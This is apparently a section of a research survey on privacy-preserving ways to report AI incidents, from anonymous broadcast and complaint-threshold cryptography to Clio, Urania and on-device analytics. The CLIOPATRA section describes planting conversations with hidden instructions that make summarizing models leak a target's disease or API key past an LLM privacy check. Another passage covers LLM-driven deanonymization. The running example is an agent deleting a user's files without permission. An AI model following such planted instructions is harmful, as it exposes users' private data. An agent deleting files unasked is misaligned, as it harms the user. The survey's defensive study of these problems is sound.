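Even large rounds don't fully protect someone who writes more than once. Suppose employees of an AI company use such a board, and an observer can see who connects in each round:

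| Round | Who took part | What appeared on the board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev, Ella | "Our agent deleted a customer's backups." |
| 2 | Ana, Chloe, Farid, Grace | "The backups I wrote about last week are still missing." |

The second message evidently comes from the author of the first. Only Ana and Chloe were there both times, so the group of five has shrunk to two. If a third message from the same author appears in a round that Chloe misses, the observer can narrow the group to Ana without breaking any cryptography.

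This is an *intersection attack*, and Riposte does not prevent it. Larger rounds slow it down. If a million people each take part in a random half of the rounds, two linked messages leave about 250,000 candidates, ten leave about 1,000, and twenty leave about one besides the author. But an institute that receives a serious report will want to ask questions, and each answer gives an observer another round to compare. Reporters should therefore put as much as possible into the first message, and their devices should take part in every round, even when they have nothing to send.

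### Express gives each source a private mailbox

Everyone can read Riposte's board, which is unsuitable for a report that contains a customer's data. In *Express*, Eskandarian, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues (2019) replace the public rows with private mailboxes, intended mainly for journalists and their sources. Sending a report works as follows:

1. The journalist registers a mailbox with two aggregators and gives each of them a different encryption key.
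2. The source receives the mailbox's address, a random 128-bit number, for example from a code on a business card.
3. The source's device makes a pair of DPF keys with the message at that address and sends one key to each aggregator.
4. The aggregators evaluate the keys at the registered addresses only and add the results to the mailboxes.
5. The journalist collects both shares of the mailbox, decrypts them and adds them together.

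Strangers have practically no chance of guessing the mailbox's address, so they can't overwrite it. The aggregators also check that each pair of keys marks at most one mailbox. They use a squaring test like Poplar's, inside a proof supplied by the sender, and don't need a third server.

Express doesn't need rounds, because only the journalist can open the mailbox. The aggregators re-encrypt its contents each time before sending them, so an outsider who requests every mailbox after every message can't tell which one has changed.

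Sending a 1-kilobyte message in Express took 20 milliseconds of computation on the sender's device, or 51 in a web browser. Writing and reading a message took 15 seconds with a million mailboxes and 210 milliseconds with 10,000. Hosting the two servers cost $24.68 a day, and with 100,000 mailboxes each message cost about a sixth as much as in Riposte. Eskandarian and colleagues also tested 32-kilobyte messages, which are longer than the 2019 whistleblower complaint to the US intelligence community's inspector general. *Sabre*, a 2022 successor to both systems, replaces their checks with faster ones and could serve tens of millions of participants.

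The aggregators can still see who sends a message, so Express needs null reports too. Eskandarian and colleagues suggest that news sites ask visitors for permission to send null reports from their browsers to a mailbox that nobody can open. A safety institute's website probably has too few visitors for this, so the null reports would have to come from the AI assistant's own app.

Express does not hide who reads which mailbox. A journalist who checks more often after receiving a tip may reveal something about who sent it, so mailbox owners have to check on a regular schedule. They also need a separate mailbox for each source, because a second message in the same mailbox would be added to the first and make both unreadable.

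If a source received the address in person, the journalist knows who the source is. In Wei and Heim's terms, this is confidential reporting, with cryptography hiding the source's identity from everyone else. A source who wants to be anonymous to the journalist too can choose an address, encrypt it so that only the journalist can read it, and post it on a Riposte-style board. The journalist then registers a mailbox at that address. An institute that promises anonymity would need this extra step.

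### Spectrum hides one sender in a large audience

An agent's full log may be several megabytes long, which is too large for a Riposte row. *Spectrum* (Newman, Servan-Schreiber and Devadas, 2022) addresses the case where a few people publish large files and many others only read them. Each publisher has a channel, and everyone else sends null reports of the same length. The aggregators' work per participant depends on the number of channels rather than the number of people.

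To stop others from writing to a channel, its publisher chooses a secret number α. With each message *m*, the publisher also sends shares of α × *m*, and the aggregators check that the product matches the message. Readers and others who don't know α can still send a valid null report, because α × 0 is always 0, but only the publisher can send any other message. The aggregators hold α in a form that lets them check a product but not create one, so a dishonest aggregator can't help an accomplice write to the channel.

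With 10,000 participants, Spectrum could publish a 1-megabyte document in 50 seconds and a 1-gigabyte file in 13 hours and 20 minutes. Newman and colleagues estimate that publishing the gigabyte file would cost $6.84, compared with $30.22 for Express and $218,000 for Riposte, which was designed for short messages. These figures cover only the servers. Every participant has to upload as much as the publisher, so it is much more reasonable to ask them to hide the source of a 1-megabyte log than that of a 1-gigabyte file, which would require all 10,000 people to each send a gigabyte to both aggregators.

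Newman and colleagues also found a weakness in Riposte and Express that they call an *audit attack*. A dishonest aggregator that suspects Ana can tamper with its part of the check so that her request fails and the aggregators discard it as malformed. If the expected message then doesn't appear, Ana must have written it. In Spectrum, a failed check triggers a second procedure that determines whether the participant or an aggregator cheated. If an aggregator cheated, the honest one stops the round before publishing anything.

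Spectrum doesn't stop intersection attacks, so participants have to stay online for the whole broadcast, which could take most of a day for a large file.

### Keeping a message closed until enough people complain

Riposte, Express and Spectrum deliver every text, no matter how few people sent one like it. Complaint tallies for encrypted messaging instead keep a text hidden until enough people have complained about it. They are meant to help services such as WhatsApp and Signal deal with false news. These services can't read the messages they carry, so they depend on complaints from recipients. But if a single complaint could reveal a message and its author, one hostile recipient could expose the organiser of a protest.

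The FACTS system, which Liu, Roche and colleagues (2021) present in *Fighting Fake News in Encrypted Messaging*, requires roughly a set number of complaints first. It works in four steps:

1. When Ben writes a new message, his device sends the server a scrambled fingerprint of it. The server returns a signed tag containing Ben's identity, encrypted so that only the server can read it. The tag travels with every forwarded copy.
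2. The server keeps a public table of bits, which all start at 0. The tag determines which positions in the table belong to the message, and each user also has a set of positions that they may change.
3. To complain, Ana's device changes a 0 to a 1 at a position that is in both sets. If there is none, it changes another of her positions, so the server can't tell the difference.
4. The device of anyone who has the message can count the 1s at its positions. Once there are enough, it sends the message and tag to the server, which decrypts Ben's identity.

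Until then, the server knows that Ana complained but not about what. It may be able to guess from the timing, for example if Ben sent her a message a minute earlier.

Complaints about other messages also fill some of the positions. For a threshold of 100 and up to a million complaints in total, each message has 741 positions in a table of 96 million bits. After a million complaints, about 8 of those 741 bits will be 1 even if none were about that message. The device allows for this average, but the actual number varies, so the method works best for thresholds in the hundreds or higher. In simulations with thresholds from 100 to 1,000, the number of complaints needed varied by at most about 3.5%.

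The table takes up 12 megabytes. Originating a 2-megabyte message took 98 milliseconds, of which 80 were network delay. Complaints are slower to process because the server has to handle them one at a time. With a round trip of 200 milliseconds, the server can handle at most 432,000 complaints a day, less than half of what the table can hold. Liu and colleagues suggest separate servers for different regions.

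FACTS has only one server, which must follow the rules. Because it signs the tags, a dishonest server could attribute any message to anyone.

### Exact thresholds with two servers

Bell and Eskandarian (2024), in *Anonymous Complaint Aggregation for Secure Messaging*, split the work between the messaging platform and an independent moderator. This gives an exact threshold, which can also be small:

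1. Ana's device computes a hash *h* of the message, disguises it by raising it to a random power *r*, and applies her secret key *a*. It sends the result, h^(ra), to the platform with a proof that she used her own key.
2. The platform applies its own secret key *p* and returns h^(rap).
3. The device encrypts this value for the moderator together with *h*, *r* and a copy of the message that only the platform can open. It sends the package to the platform, which shuffles it with others and passes them on.
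4. The moderator removes *r* and gets h^(ap). This tag is the same whenever Ana complains about the same message, so the moderator can discard her repeats. It doesn't reveal who she is.
5. When enough different tags have arrived for one message, the moderator sends the sealed copies to the platform with a proof that the threshold was met. The platform opens them and traces the author.

| | Platform learns | Moderator learns |
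|---|---|---|
| Before the threshold | Who sent complaints, but not about what | The hash of each message and its number of complaints, but no names |
| After the threshold | The message and its original author | Nothing more |

Even then, the platform doesn't learn from the proof which users complained about the message. Devices can also send random complaints as null reports, so the platform can't be sure who had a real complaint.

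A complaint took 360 microseconds on the user's device, 327 on the platform's server and 760 on the moderator's, and required 944 bytes of communication. The proof takes much longer. The moderator needs 14.2 seconds to hide one complaint among 100,000 and has to repeat this for every complaint the threshold requires. For a threshold of 100, this takes about 24 minutes on a single processor core, and the platform needs another 26 minutes to check the result. This is practical because the proof is needed only for messages that reach the threshold, and the work is easy to divide among machines.

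The platform and the moderator must not collude, because together they could identify the author after a single complaint. A recipient can also bypass both systems by handing the message and its tag directly to a platform that is willing to cheat.

An AI safety institute could use such a tally for harmful material that reaches many people in the same form, like a plug-in whose instructions make agents delete files. It would not work for ordinary conversations with an assistant, since each one is different and usually only one person sees it.

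### A group that complains falsely

If the threshold is 100, any 100 people who dislike a message can open it, however harmless it is. One person with 100 accounts can do the same, and Bell and Eskandarian leave it to the platform to keep out fake users. Their duplicate tags do prevent a group smaller than the threshold from opening a message by complaining repeatedly.

FACTS has no such tags, so a group can be smaller than the threshold. Liu and colleagues prove that a group of colluding users can't open a message, except with probability 2^(−λ), if it has no more than

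(t − 2.1√(λt)) / L

members, where *t* is the threshold and *L* is the number of complaints each user may make. With a threshold of 1,000 and a failure probability of about one in a trillion (λ = 40), this protects against 580 users with one complaint each, but only 145 with four each. For a threshold of 100 the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee at that level.

The proof rules out attacks by groups of these sizes, and an actual attack takes more people. On average, a user's positions overlap with those of a given message in only three or four places, which limits how often one person's complaints can count. With no limit on complaints, just under 300 users would still probably be enough to reach a threshold of 1,000.

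Liu and colleagues suggest that a person review each opened message before the platform acts on it. The review could save an innocent author from losing their account, but by then the platform will have read the message and learned who wrote it.

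## Clio and CLIOPATRA: reports that carry conversation logs

People who describe a deletion in their own words usually leave out details an engineer needs to reproduce it. The agent's log contains those details: the prompts, the outputs, every tool call with its file path, the account and session numbers, and the times. Express or Spectrum could deliver such a log without revealing which device sent it, but the log's contents may still identify the sender to an investigator who reads it.

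### Ten lines of a log

Suppose Ana asks an agent to renumber the chapters of her thesis, and the agent deletes them. Her device keeps this invented log:

| Line | Content | How it can identify Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session 81f0-22c7 opened on 3 November 2026 at 14:02:11 | Developer's records |
| 2 | Account 5530917, paid plan | Developer's records |
| 3 | Model version 4.1, Windows, English | Hardly at all |
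| 4 | Request to renumber a thesis on tin mining in medieval Cornwall | In combination |
| 5 | Tool call: list the files in C:\Users\ana.trevena\Thesis | Directly |
| 6 | Tool result: 212 files, 1.37 gigabytes | Developer's records |
| 7 | Tool call at 14:03:40: delete the folder "Chapters" | Developer's records |
| 8 | Warning: agent did not ask for permission | Hardly at all |
| 9 | Request to get the chapters back before Thursday's meeting with a supervisor in Exeter | In combination |
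| 10 | Draft email to the university's help desk, with Ana's student number | Directly |

Software can easily find and remove the user name in line 5 and the student number in line 10. Lines 4 and 9 are harder to catch because each is harmless by itself. Together they could identify the user, since very few people in Exeter can be writing a thesis on medieval tin mining.

The developer can look up the session number, the account number and the times, though they mean nothing to a stranger. If a million users each open ten sessions a week, about 17 sessions start every second. The time in line 1 narrows the search to about 17 sessions, and a deletion exactly 89 seconds later probably leaves only one. Removing both the numbers and the times would not help much if the developer stores conversations, because it could search for the wording of line 4. This is a serious problem for a reporter who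 works for the developer. It also affects ordinary users, since an institute will often want to pass a log to the developer to get the fault fixed.

Secret sharing cannot solve this, because an investigator has to recombine a log's shares to read it, which restores the same text that was on Ana's device. A language model could read the logs inside sealed hardware that keeps out even its operator, but someone outside would still read what the model wrote about the logs.

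### Finding a writer from the text

Until recently, a log without names was fairly safe in practice, because working out who wrote it took a skilled person hours. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have changed this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They studied 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News whose identities were known because they had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts, removing names, account names and links but keeping details such as employers and interests. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify the user.

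The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. It gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

These users had never tried to hide, so they were probably easier to find than most. Another test in the same study used data closer to a conversation log. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews in which an AI asked 125 scientists how they use AI. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the interviews with the 33 who had talked about their past research. It named 11 people, and Lermen's team judged nine of the names to be right. They had to check the matches by hand, so the true number is uncertain.

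They also built a version that searches large sets of profiles. It could decline to answer, and was tuned so that 99% of the answers it gave would be right. At that setting, it matched 45.1% of the Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles. An older method that doesn't use language models matched 0.1%. Matching people across different film forums on Reddit was much harder, and the system found only 2.8% of them at the same 99% level.

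Success therefore depends heavily on how much people reveal. Ana's ten lines contain much less information than years of forum posts, but a log from a long working session could contain more than an interview. The number of candidates matters too. An employer looking for the author of a report among 500 employees has a much easier task than someone searching all of LinkedIn.

### How Clio describes conversations in groups

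An institute could avoid passing logs around by publishing only descriptions of groups of them. Anthropic does this with the conversations people have with Claude. Its system, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*, works in five steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
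2. Another model turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard method called k-means then sorts the embeddings into clusters. It assigns each one to the nearest of a set of centres, moves each centre to the middle of its cluster, and repeats.
3. Clio drops any cluster that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
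4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private information.
5. A model rates each description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5. Clio removes those rated 1 or 2.

Unlike Poplar, Mastic and STAR, Clio can group reports that describe the same failure in different words. "The agent deleted my files" and "Claude wiped my folder" have similar embeddings, so they would probably end up in the same cluster. Nobody has to list the failure in advance. Anthropic has used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines, a pattern that was not visible in any single conversation.

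In a test with 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics were known, Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Tamkin and colleagues also checked Clio's output on 5,000 real conversations and found no clusters containing private information.

Clio protects users from people who read its descriptions, including Anthropic's own analysts, but Anthropic still holds the raw conversations. An institute that wanted to use Clio on incident logs would have to collect the logs first. Clio also offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Tamkin and colleagues say that differential privacy is difficult to apply to rich written descriptions, so they rely on several imperfect layers of protection.

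Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The groups saw only the descriptions and totals, which Anthropic then published.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) has useful guidance for counting incidents this way. If researchers ask the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one in every conversation, so the question needs a "nothing notable" option. Dropping small groups from the results does not always hide them. If a cluster of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", the missing conversation must be "high".

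### Planting conversations next to a target

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, March 2026) presents an attack on systems like Clio. The attacker knows a few facts about a target and wants to learn something private that the target told an AI assistant. In the main experiment, the attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which of 47 diseases the target has. The attacker also knows which models the system uses and the minimum cluster size, and can read the published descriptions.

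The attacker opens accounts and plants conversations that resemble the target's, so that they end up in the same cluster. The cluster is then large enough to publish, although the target wrote the only genuine conversation in it. The planted conversations also contain hidden instructions that lead the models to include the private detail in the cluster's description. The Leader in a DAP system could similarly expose Ana by surrounding her report with 999 of its own.

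Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Anthropic's system, not the live one. They ran the copy on 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, and added invented medical conversations as targets. They repeated the attack for 100 targets, using four families of models in place of the ones Anthropic runs. A strong model given only the age, gender and symptom guessed the disease correctly in 22% of cases.

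| Models | Correct when the attacker always guesses | Targets named when the attacker guesses only if confident | Correct among those named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

Claude gave the best protection, perhaps because Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for it. The attacker still learned the diseases of 17 of the 100 targets and knew the answers were reliable.

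The attack exposed a smaller share of targets as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it exposed 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The 2% still matters because the larger dataset gave those two people no extra protection.

A second experiment used conversations closer to an agent's log. The targets were invented requests for help building an app, and they contained an API key, a password that lets software use an online service. The attack recovered the key from 56 of 100 conversations. The requests told the assistant to keep the key exactly as written, which may have made the first summary more likely to include it. The attack might recover keys less often from real logs, but real logs often contain them.

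Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's final privacy check on 163 descriptions, across the four families, from which they had extracted a disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half the best possible rating. Its output justified the ratings on the grounds that the descriptions contained no names and that age, gender and common symptoms were too general to identify anyone. The check considered each detail separately, which is the same mistake as clearing lines 4 and 9 of Ana's log one at a time.

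Human reviewers might notice a strange description, and Anthropic's staff check every one before sharing it with outside researchers. But a disguised version of the attack makes the description appear to be about something harmless. With Claude models and five known symptoms, this version exposed 25% of targets, almost as many as the original.

### Would it work in practice?

Anthropic accepts that an attacker could plant conversations but considers this far too difficult for what the attacker would gain. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what the researchers were asking. It also analyses a random sample, which would leave out most of the planted conversations. Anthropic gave the pilot's results to a privacy group at Imperial College London, which spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. The group did link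 one cluster to a popular open-source tool, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

Annamalai and colleagues respond that the audit did not consider this attack. The Imperial group worked from finished results and did not plant anything. Annamalai and colleagues also point out that outside researchers, or people those researchers know, could learn about a study before it starts.

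Anthropic is probably right that the attack is impractical today against Claude's normal traffic, because an attacker might have to plant millions of conversations for enough of them to reach the sample. But an incident reporting system would lose most of this protection. The institute would want to analyse every report, everyone would know what it was asking, and reporting would always be open. It might also receive only a few thousand logs a month, and the attack worked best on small collections.

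### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

A US court has had to decide whether conversation logs are safe to hand over once identifying details are removed. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and wanted its ChatGPT logs to see how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified logs. In December, she refused to reconsider because OpenAI had not shown that users' privacy was still at risk, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

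OpenAI had offered to search the logs itself and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected this and upheld the order in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards Wang had considered sufficient. The sample was much smaller than the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order governed how the parties could use it.

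The decision does not show that de-identified logs are safe to publish. The protective order limits what a known group of recipients may do with them, but a stranger who found the logs online could run the kind of search that Lermen and colleagues tested.

Removing too much also causes problems. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding its ability to search them, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The sample was allegedly so heavily redacted that it was unusable, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. The article also describes testimony that OpenAI had already built a collection of about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own use. In early November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main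 copyright questions, as Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

One critic of OpenAI's privacy argument, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law (*OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*) that a company that really cared about privacy would collect less data and keep it no longer than necessary. An institute can also protect privacy by collecting less, since a court can't order it to produce logs it never received. Developers have less choice, because some laws require them to keep logs.

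### Urania limits what one conversation can change

Clio's protection depends on models following instructions. Researchers at Google designed a similar system whose guarantee holds even if the models fail. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use differential privacy to limit the influence of each conversation. Urania works as follows:

1. A model summarises each conversation and converts the summary into an embedding, as in Clio.
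2. A version of k-means with added noise chooses the centres of the clusters, and each conversation goes to the nearest centre.
3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that fall below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations in each cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords and adds noise to each count.
5. A model writes a description of the cluster from the most frequent keywords. It never sees the conversations or their summaries.

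An attacker can still surround Ana's conversation with planted ones and trick the model that picks the keywords. But her conversation can add at most one vote to each of five keywords. If the keyword counts have an ε of 1, the noise in each count is typically about 7, which hides a single vote. Her name also can't appear in the description unless it is already on the list.

The three noisy steps each use part of the total ε, and the list of keywords uses another part if it comes from private conversations. In the experiments, the total ε ranged from about 5 to about 17. An ε of 5 allows a probability to change by a factor of up to 148, and an ε of 17 by up to 24 million, which is almost no guarantee.

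Privacy was expensive in terms of detail. Liu and colleagues took the topics that a simplified version of Clio found in the same conversations and measured how many Urania also covered:

| Setting | Approximate total ε | Share of topics covered | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest privacy | 17 | 72.3% | About 3,700 |
| Slightly stronger | 14 | 46.1% | About 3,300 |
| Strongest privacy | 5 | 7.8% | About 300 |

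Between the first two settings, Urania lost only 11% of the clusters but more than a third of the topics it had covered. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics disappeared. Rare ones seem most likely, which would be a serious drawback for a system meant to detect new failures. Oddly, a model comparing the descriptions chose Urania's over the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of cases, but when it graded them separately, both averaged less than 1.4 out of 5.

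Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. With Claude models, only 48% of the attacker's confident answers were right at an ε of 25 and 65% at an ε of 50, compared with 100% for Clio. Even very weak privacy settings made the attack less reliable, partly because the noise sometimes put the wrong disease into a description. In an incident system, the same noise could produce descriptions of agent failures that nobody had reported.

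Urania's guarantee is per conversation, not per person. If Ana had 20 conversations in the data, the ε for all of them together would be 20 times as large. Someone whose agent fails every week would therefore have much less protection than someone whose agent fails once.

### From descriptions to tables

Several researchers built on Urania in 2026, and most of their systems rely less on free descriptions and more on fixed questions. In the largest application so far, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to make or edit images. They sorted these into about 800 clusters and had a model answer 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation. They also dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations.

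The total ε for everything they published was at most 0.04 for each conversation, so including a conversation could change the probability of any result by only about 4%. This guarantee is far stronger than in the original experiments, and was possible because they looked for common patterns in a random sample of an enormous number of conversations. An institute that counted every report would need noise of about 35 in either direction to publish a single count with the same ε. That hardly matters for a count of 2,500, but it would hide a failure that three people had reported.

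*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions analysts want to answer. The system identifies the attributes those questions involve, sorts each conversation into categories for each attribute, and publishes an artificial table with nearly the same statistics as the real one. With an ε of 1, a model given only this table answered 63% of factual questions about WildChat correctly, compared with 6% when given only Urania's output. The comparison favours SHIP, which is designed to answer such questions, while Urania is meant for open-ended exploration.

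SHIP did badly when the order of events mattered. It mostly missed the longer sequences of topics that people moved through in a conversation, because each complete sequence was too rare to be detected above the noise. This would be a problem with AI agents, whose failures often consist of several steps that are harmless by themselves.

Razeghi's *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) has the design closest to a list of incident codes. It sets a list of concepts before anyone looks at the private texts. Each text becomes a row of numbers that covers a few of these concepts and adds up to at most 1. The system adds each user's rows together and scales the result down if it exceeds a set limit. If the limit is 2 and Ana's ten reports add up to 10, it divides all her numbers by 5. Her influence stays within the limit no matter how often she reports, which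 fixes the weakness in Urania.

The system then adds noise to the totals, and a language model writes a summary from the noisy totals alone. A separate program checks that the summary contains no number or ranking that the totals don't support.

Razeghi's system needs a trusted organisation that can read all the texts. With a fixed list, however, software on the user's device could sort the text and send only shares of the resulting numbers, so the text would never have to leave the device. Aggregators could add up the shares as they would for any other count.

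### What can safely go into a report

Ana's device could reduce her ten-line log to a few fields:

| In the log | In the report |
|---|---|
| Session opened on 3 November at 14:02:11 | Week of 2 November |
| Model version 4.1 | Model version 4.1 |
| Agent deleted a folder and did not ask for permission | Code for "agent deleted files without permission" |
| 212 files, 1.37 gigabytes | 100 to 999 files |
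| Prompts, outputs, file paths, account and session numbers | Nothing |

The report should have no comment box, not even an optional one. People would use it to explain what happened, and explanations like those in lines 4 and 9 reveal who sent the report.

Even coarse fields can identify someone when combined. With 50 codes, 20 model versions, 16 kinds of tool and four ranges for the number of files, there are 64,000 possible reports. If the institute receives 1,000 reports a week and they are spread fairly evenly, nearly all will be unique. The reporter should therefore send the fields as shares, and the aggregators should publish totals for only one or two fields at a time, with noise.

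Leaving out the text also makes mistakes harder to find. In Anthropic's pilot, badly worded questions put conversations into misleading categories, and this was hard to notice because nobody could read the conversations. Anthropic had the researchers test their questions on WildChat first, which helped, but some questions that worked there failed on real Claude conversations. An institute would have the same difficulty with its incident codes, but it could test them on logs from volunteers who use agents for real work.

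If the number of deletions doubles, the institute will want details that the codes don't contain. It could publish a multiple-choice question, such as whether the deleted folder was on a shared drive, and devices that still had their logs could answer in the next weekly message. Each question uses up some of the privacy budget, so the institute couldn't ask many. It would also have to guess the possible causes in advance. If none of its guesses were right, it would need a few users willing to send their logs and be identified.

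## Google's private analytics: counting failures of AI that runs on phones

When an AI system runs entirely on a phone, its developer has no logs to analyse. One example is SafetyCore, an Android service that classifies images for other apps. In Google Messages, it blurs pictures that may contain nudity and warns users before they open or send one. According to Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, the service classifies images on the phone and doesn't share the results with Google. Google admits the warnings sometimes flag harmless pictures and miss nude ones, but without results from phones it can't easily tell how often.

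Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, describe how Google intends to measure how often SafetyCore's warnings are right, using only metadata. Phones send encrypted numbers, and Google can decrypt only a noisy total. Unlike Firefox's system, this one doesn't need a second organisation to run a server. The May 2026 announcement says in one place that the team is already using the method and in another that SafetyCore "will leverage" it. It gives no results, noise level or number of phones. In September, Android Authority still described SafetyCore as a service that claims not to share its results with Google.

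### One encrypted message

Google's older protocols for adding up encrypted values required phones to stay online for several rounds of messages. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) points out that if ten phones check in each second, gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes, and some of the first may drop out before then. The Willow protocol needs only one message from each phone. Gascón and Raykova, who helped develop it, don't name the protocol behind the SafetyCore system, but their description matches Willow.

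Each phone hides its report behind a mask that it computes from a secret key. Suppose there are three incident codes and a public row of numbers, 17, 42, 68. Ana's phone picks the key 3, multiplies the row by 3 and adds her report, all modulo 100.

| | Key | Mask | Report | Masked report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 51, 26, 4 | 0, 1, 0 | 51, 27, 4 |
| Ben | 8 | 36, 36, 44 | 0, 0, 0 | 36, 36, 44 |
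| Chloe | 5 | 85, 10, 40 | 0, 1, 0 | 85, 11, 40 |
| Sum, modulo 100 | 16 | 72, 72, 88 | 0, 2, 0 | 72, 74, 88 |

The server receives only the masked reports, which add up to 72, 74, 88. If it learns that the keys add up to 16, it can compute the combined mask and subtract it to get 0, 2, 0, without learning any single key.

To make this possible, each phone also encrypts its key for a small committee of other phones. The server adds the encrypted keys without decrypting them, and the committee decrypts only the sum. Each member holds part of the decryption key. Bell-Clark and colleagues used 100 members in their experiments. The committee never handles the reports, so a longer list of codes doesn't increase its work.

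With masks this simple, the server could work out Ana's key from her message. In the real scheme, phones add a small random error to every entry. Finding the key then requires solving a lattice problem, which even quantum computers are not expected to do. Stored messages should therefore be safer than uploads to DAP servers that use X25519.

### Tricks for unlocking a single report

A dishonest server could ask the committee to unlock just Ana's key and pretend that it was a sum. To prevent this, Willow requires the server to build a tree whose bottom row holds a sealed fingerprint of each phone's encrypted key. Each fingerprint higher up is the sum of the two below it, so the top one corresponds to the total. A second committee, which may overlap with the first, checks the tree before the first one unlocks anything.

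In another trick, a fake phone waits until Ana and Ben have sent their encrypted keys, then adds them together and submits the negative of the result, without knowing what it contains. When Chloe's key arrives, Ana's and Ben's keys cancel out, so the sum is Chloe's own key, 5, which unlocks her report. Willow prevents this by making each phone prove that it knows the key it encrypted. In *WillowFold*, Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) found that these proofs needed a stronger security property than Willow had required, and fixed this. They also made the tree much easier to check. For eight million phones, a committee member can verify a proof of less than 60 kilobytes in under a second.

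Two kinds of cheating remain possible. Willow doesn't check what is in a report, so a phone could add 1,000 to a count, although Bell-Clark and colleagues think existing range checks would fit the scheme. A server can also surround one real report with fake ones, and only adding noise to the total can counter this.

Willow also sends more data than function secret sharing. For a table of 100,000 entries, a phone uploads just under 500 kilobytes and the server spends 407 milliseconds on each report. A DPF key for the same table is about 300 bytes. But it is much easier to find a helper for Willow. A charity could take the committee's place with a small server, since the work would not grow with the table's size.

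### A language model that reads the transcripts

Phones running SafetyCore have to turn events into numbers before they send anything, but an earlier Google system accepts text. The developers of Recorder, a Pixel phone app that transcribes and summarises voice recordings, wanted to know what people record. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how a language model sorts the transcripts inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it runs, a process called *attestation*.

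Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, set out the steps:

1. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches an access policy, a list of the programs that may process it.
2. A key service, itself inside a TEE, gives the decryption key only to those programs. The phone checks beforehand that the key service and the policy appear in a public log, so outsiders can compare them with the published code.
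3. The model, Gemma 3 with four billion parameters, reads each transcript separately and assigns it a category.
4. Another program counts the categories, adds noise and releases the totals to Google.

In an invented example from *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026), a voice note about an insurance claim contains a client's name, policy number, phone number and home address. The model labels the note "Reminder", which adds one to that category's count. The published results omit categories that are too rare, such as "Alien encounter".

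Like Clio, this system can group texts that describe the same failure in different words. Developers can also ask new questions, such as whether the user was frustrated. The access policy fixes the amount of noise but not the question, so users can verify how well the system hides their answers without knowing what developers are asking.

The system uses only some of the transcripts from users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting, and none from other users. It processes up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch and publishes a chart of how common different topics are, with an ε of 1. Lagzdin and Ramage say this guarantee holds for each user, whereas Cheu and colleagues say the system treats each upload as a separate unit. Both can be true only if nobody contributes more than one upload to the chart. An incident counter would have to enforce such a limit, for the same reason as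 with Urania.

Even the system's settings can leak information. The system decides how much noise to add by estimating how many categories a typical upload belongs to, using the 83rd percentile. Suppose an attacker submits 82 fake uploads with one category and 17 with two, and Ana's is the only real one. Sorted by number of categories, her upload is 83rd, so an exact percentile would reveal whether she had one or two. Cheu and colleagues therefore add noise to this estimate as well.

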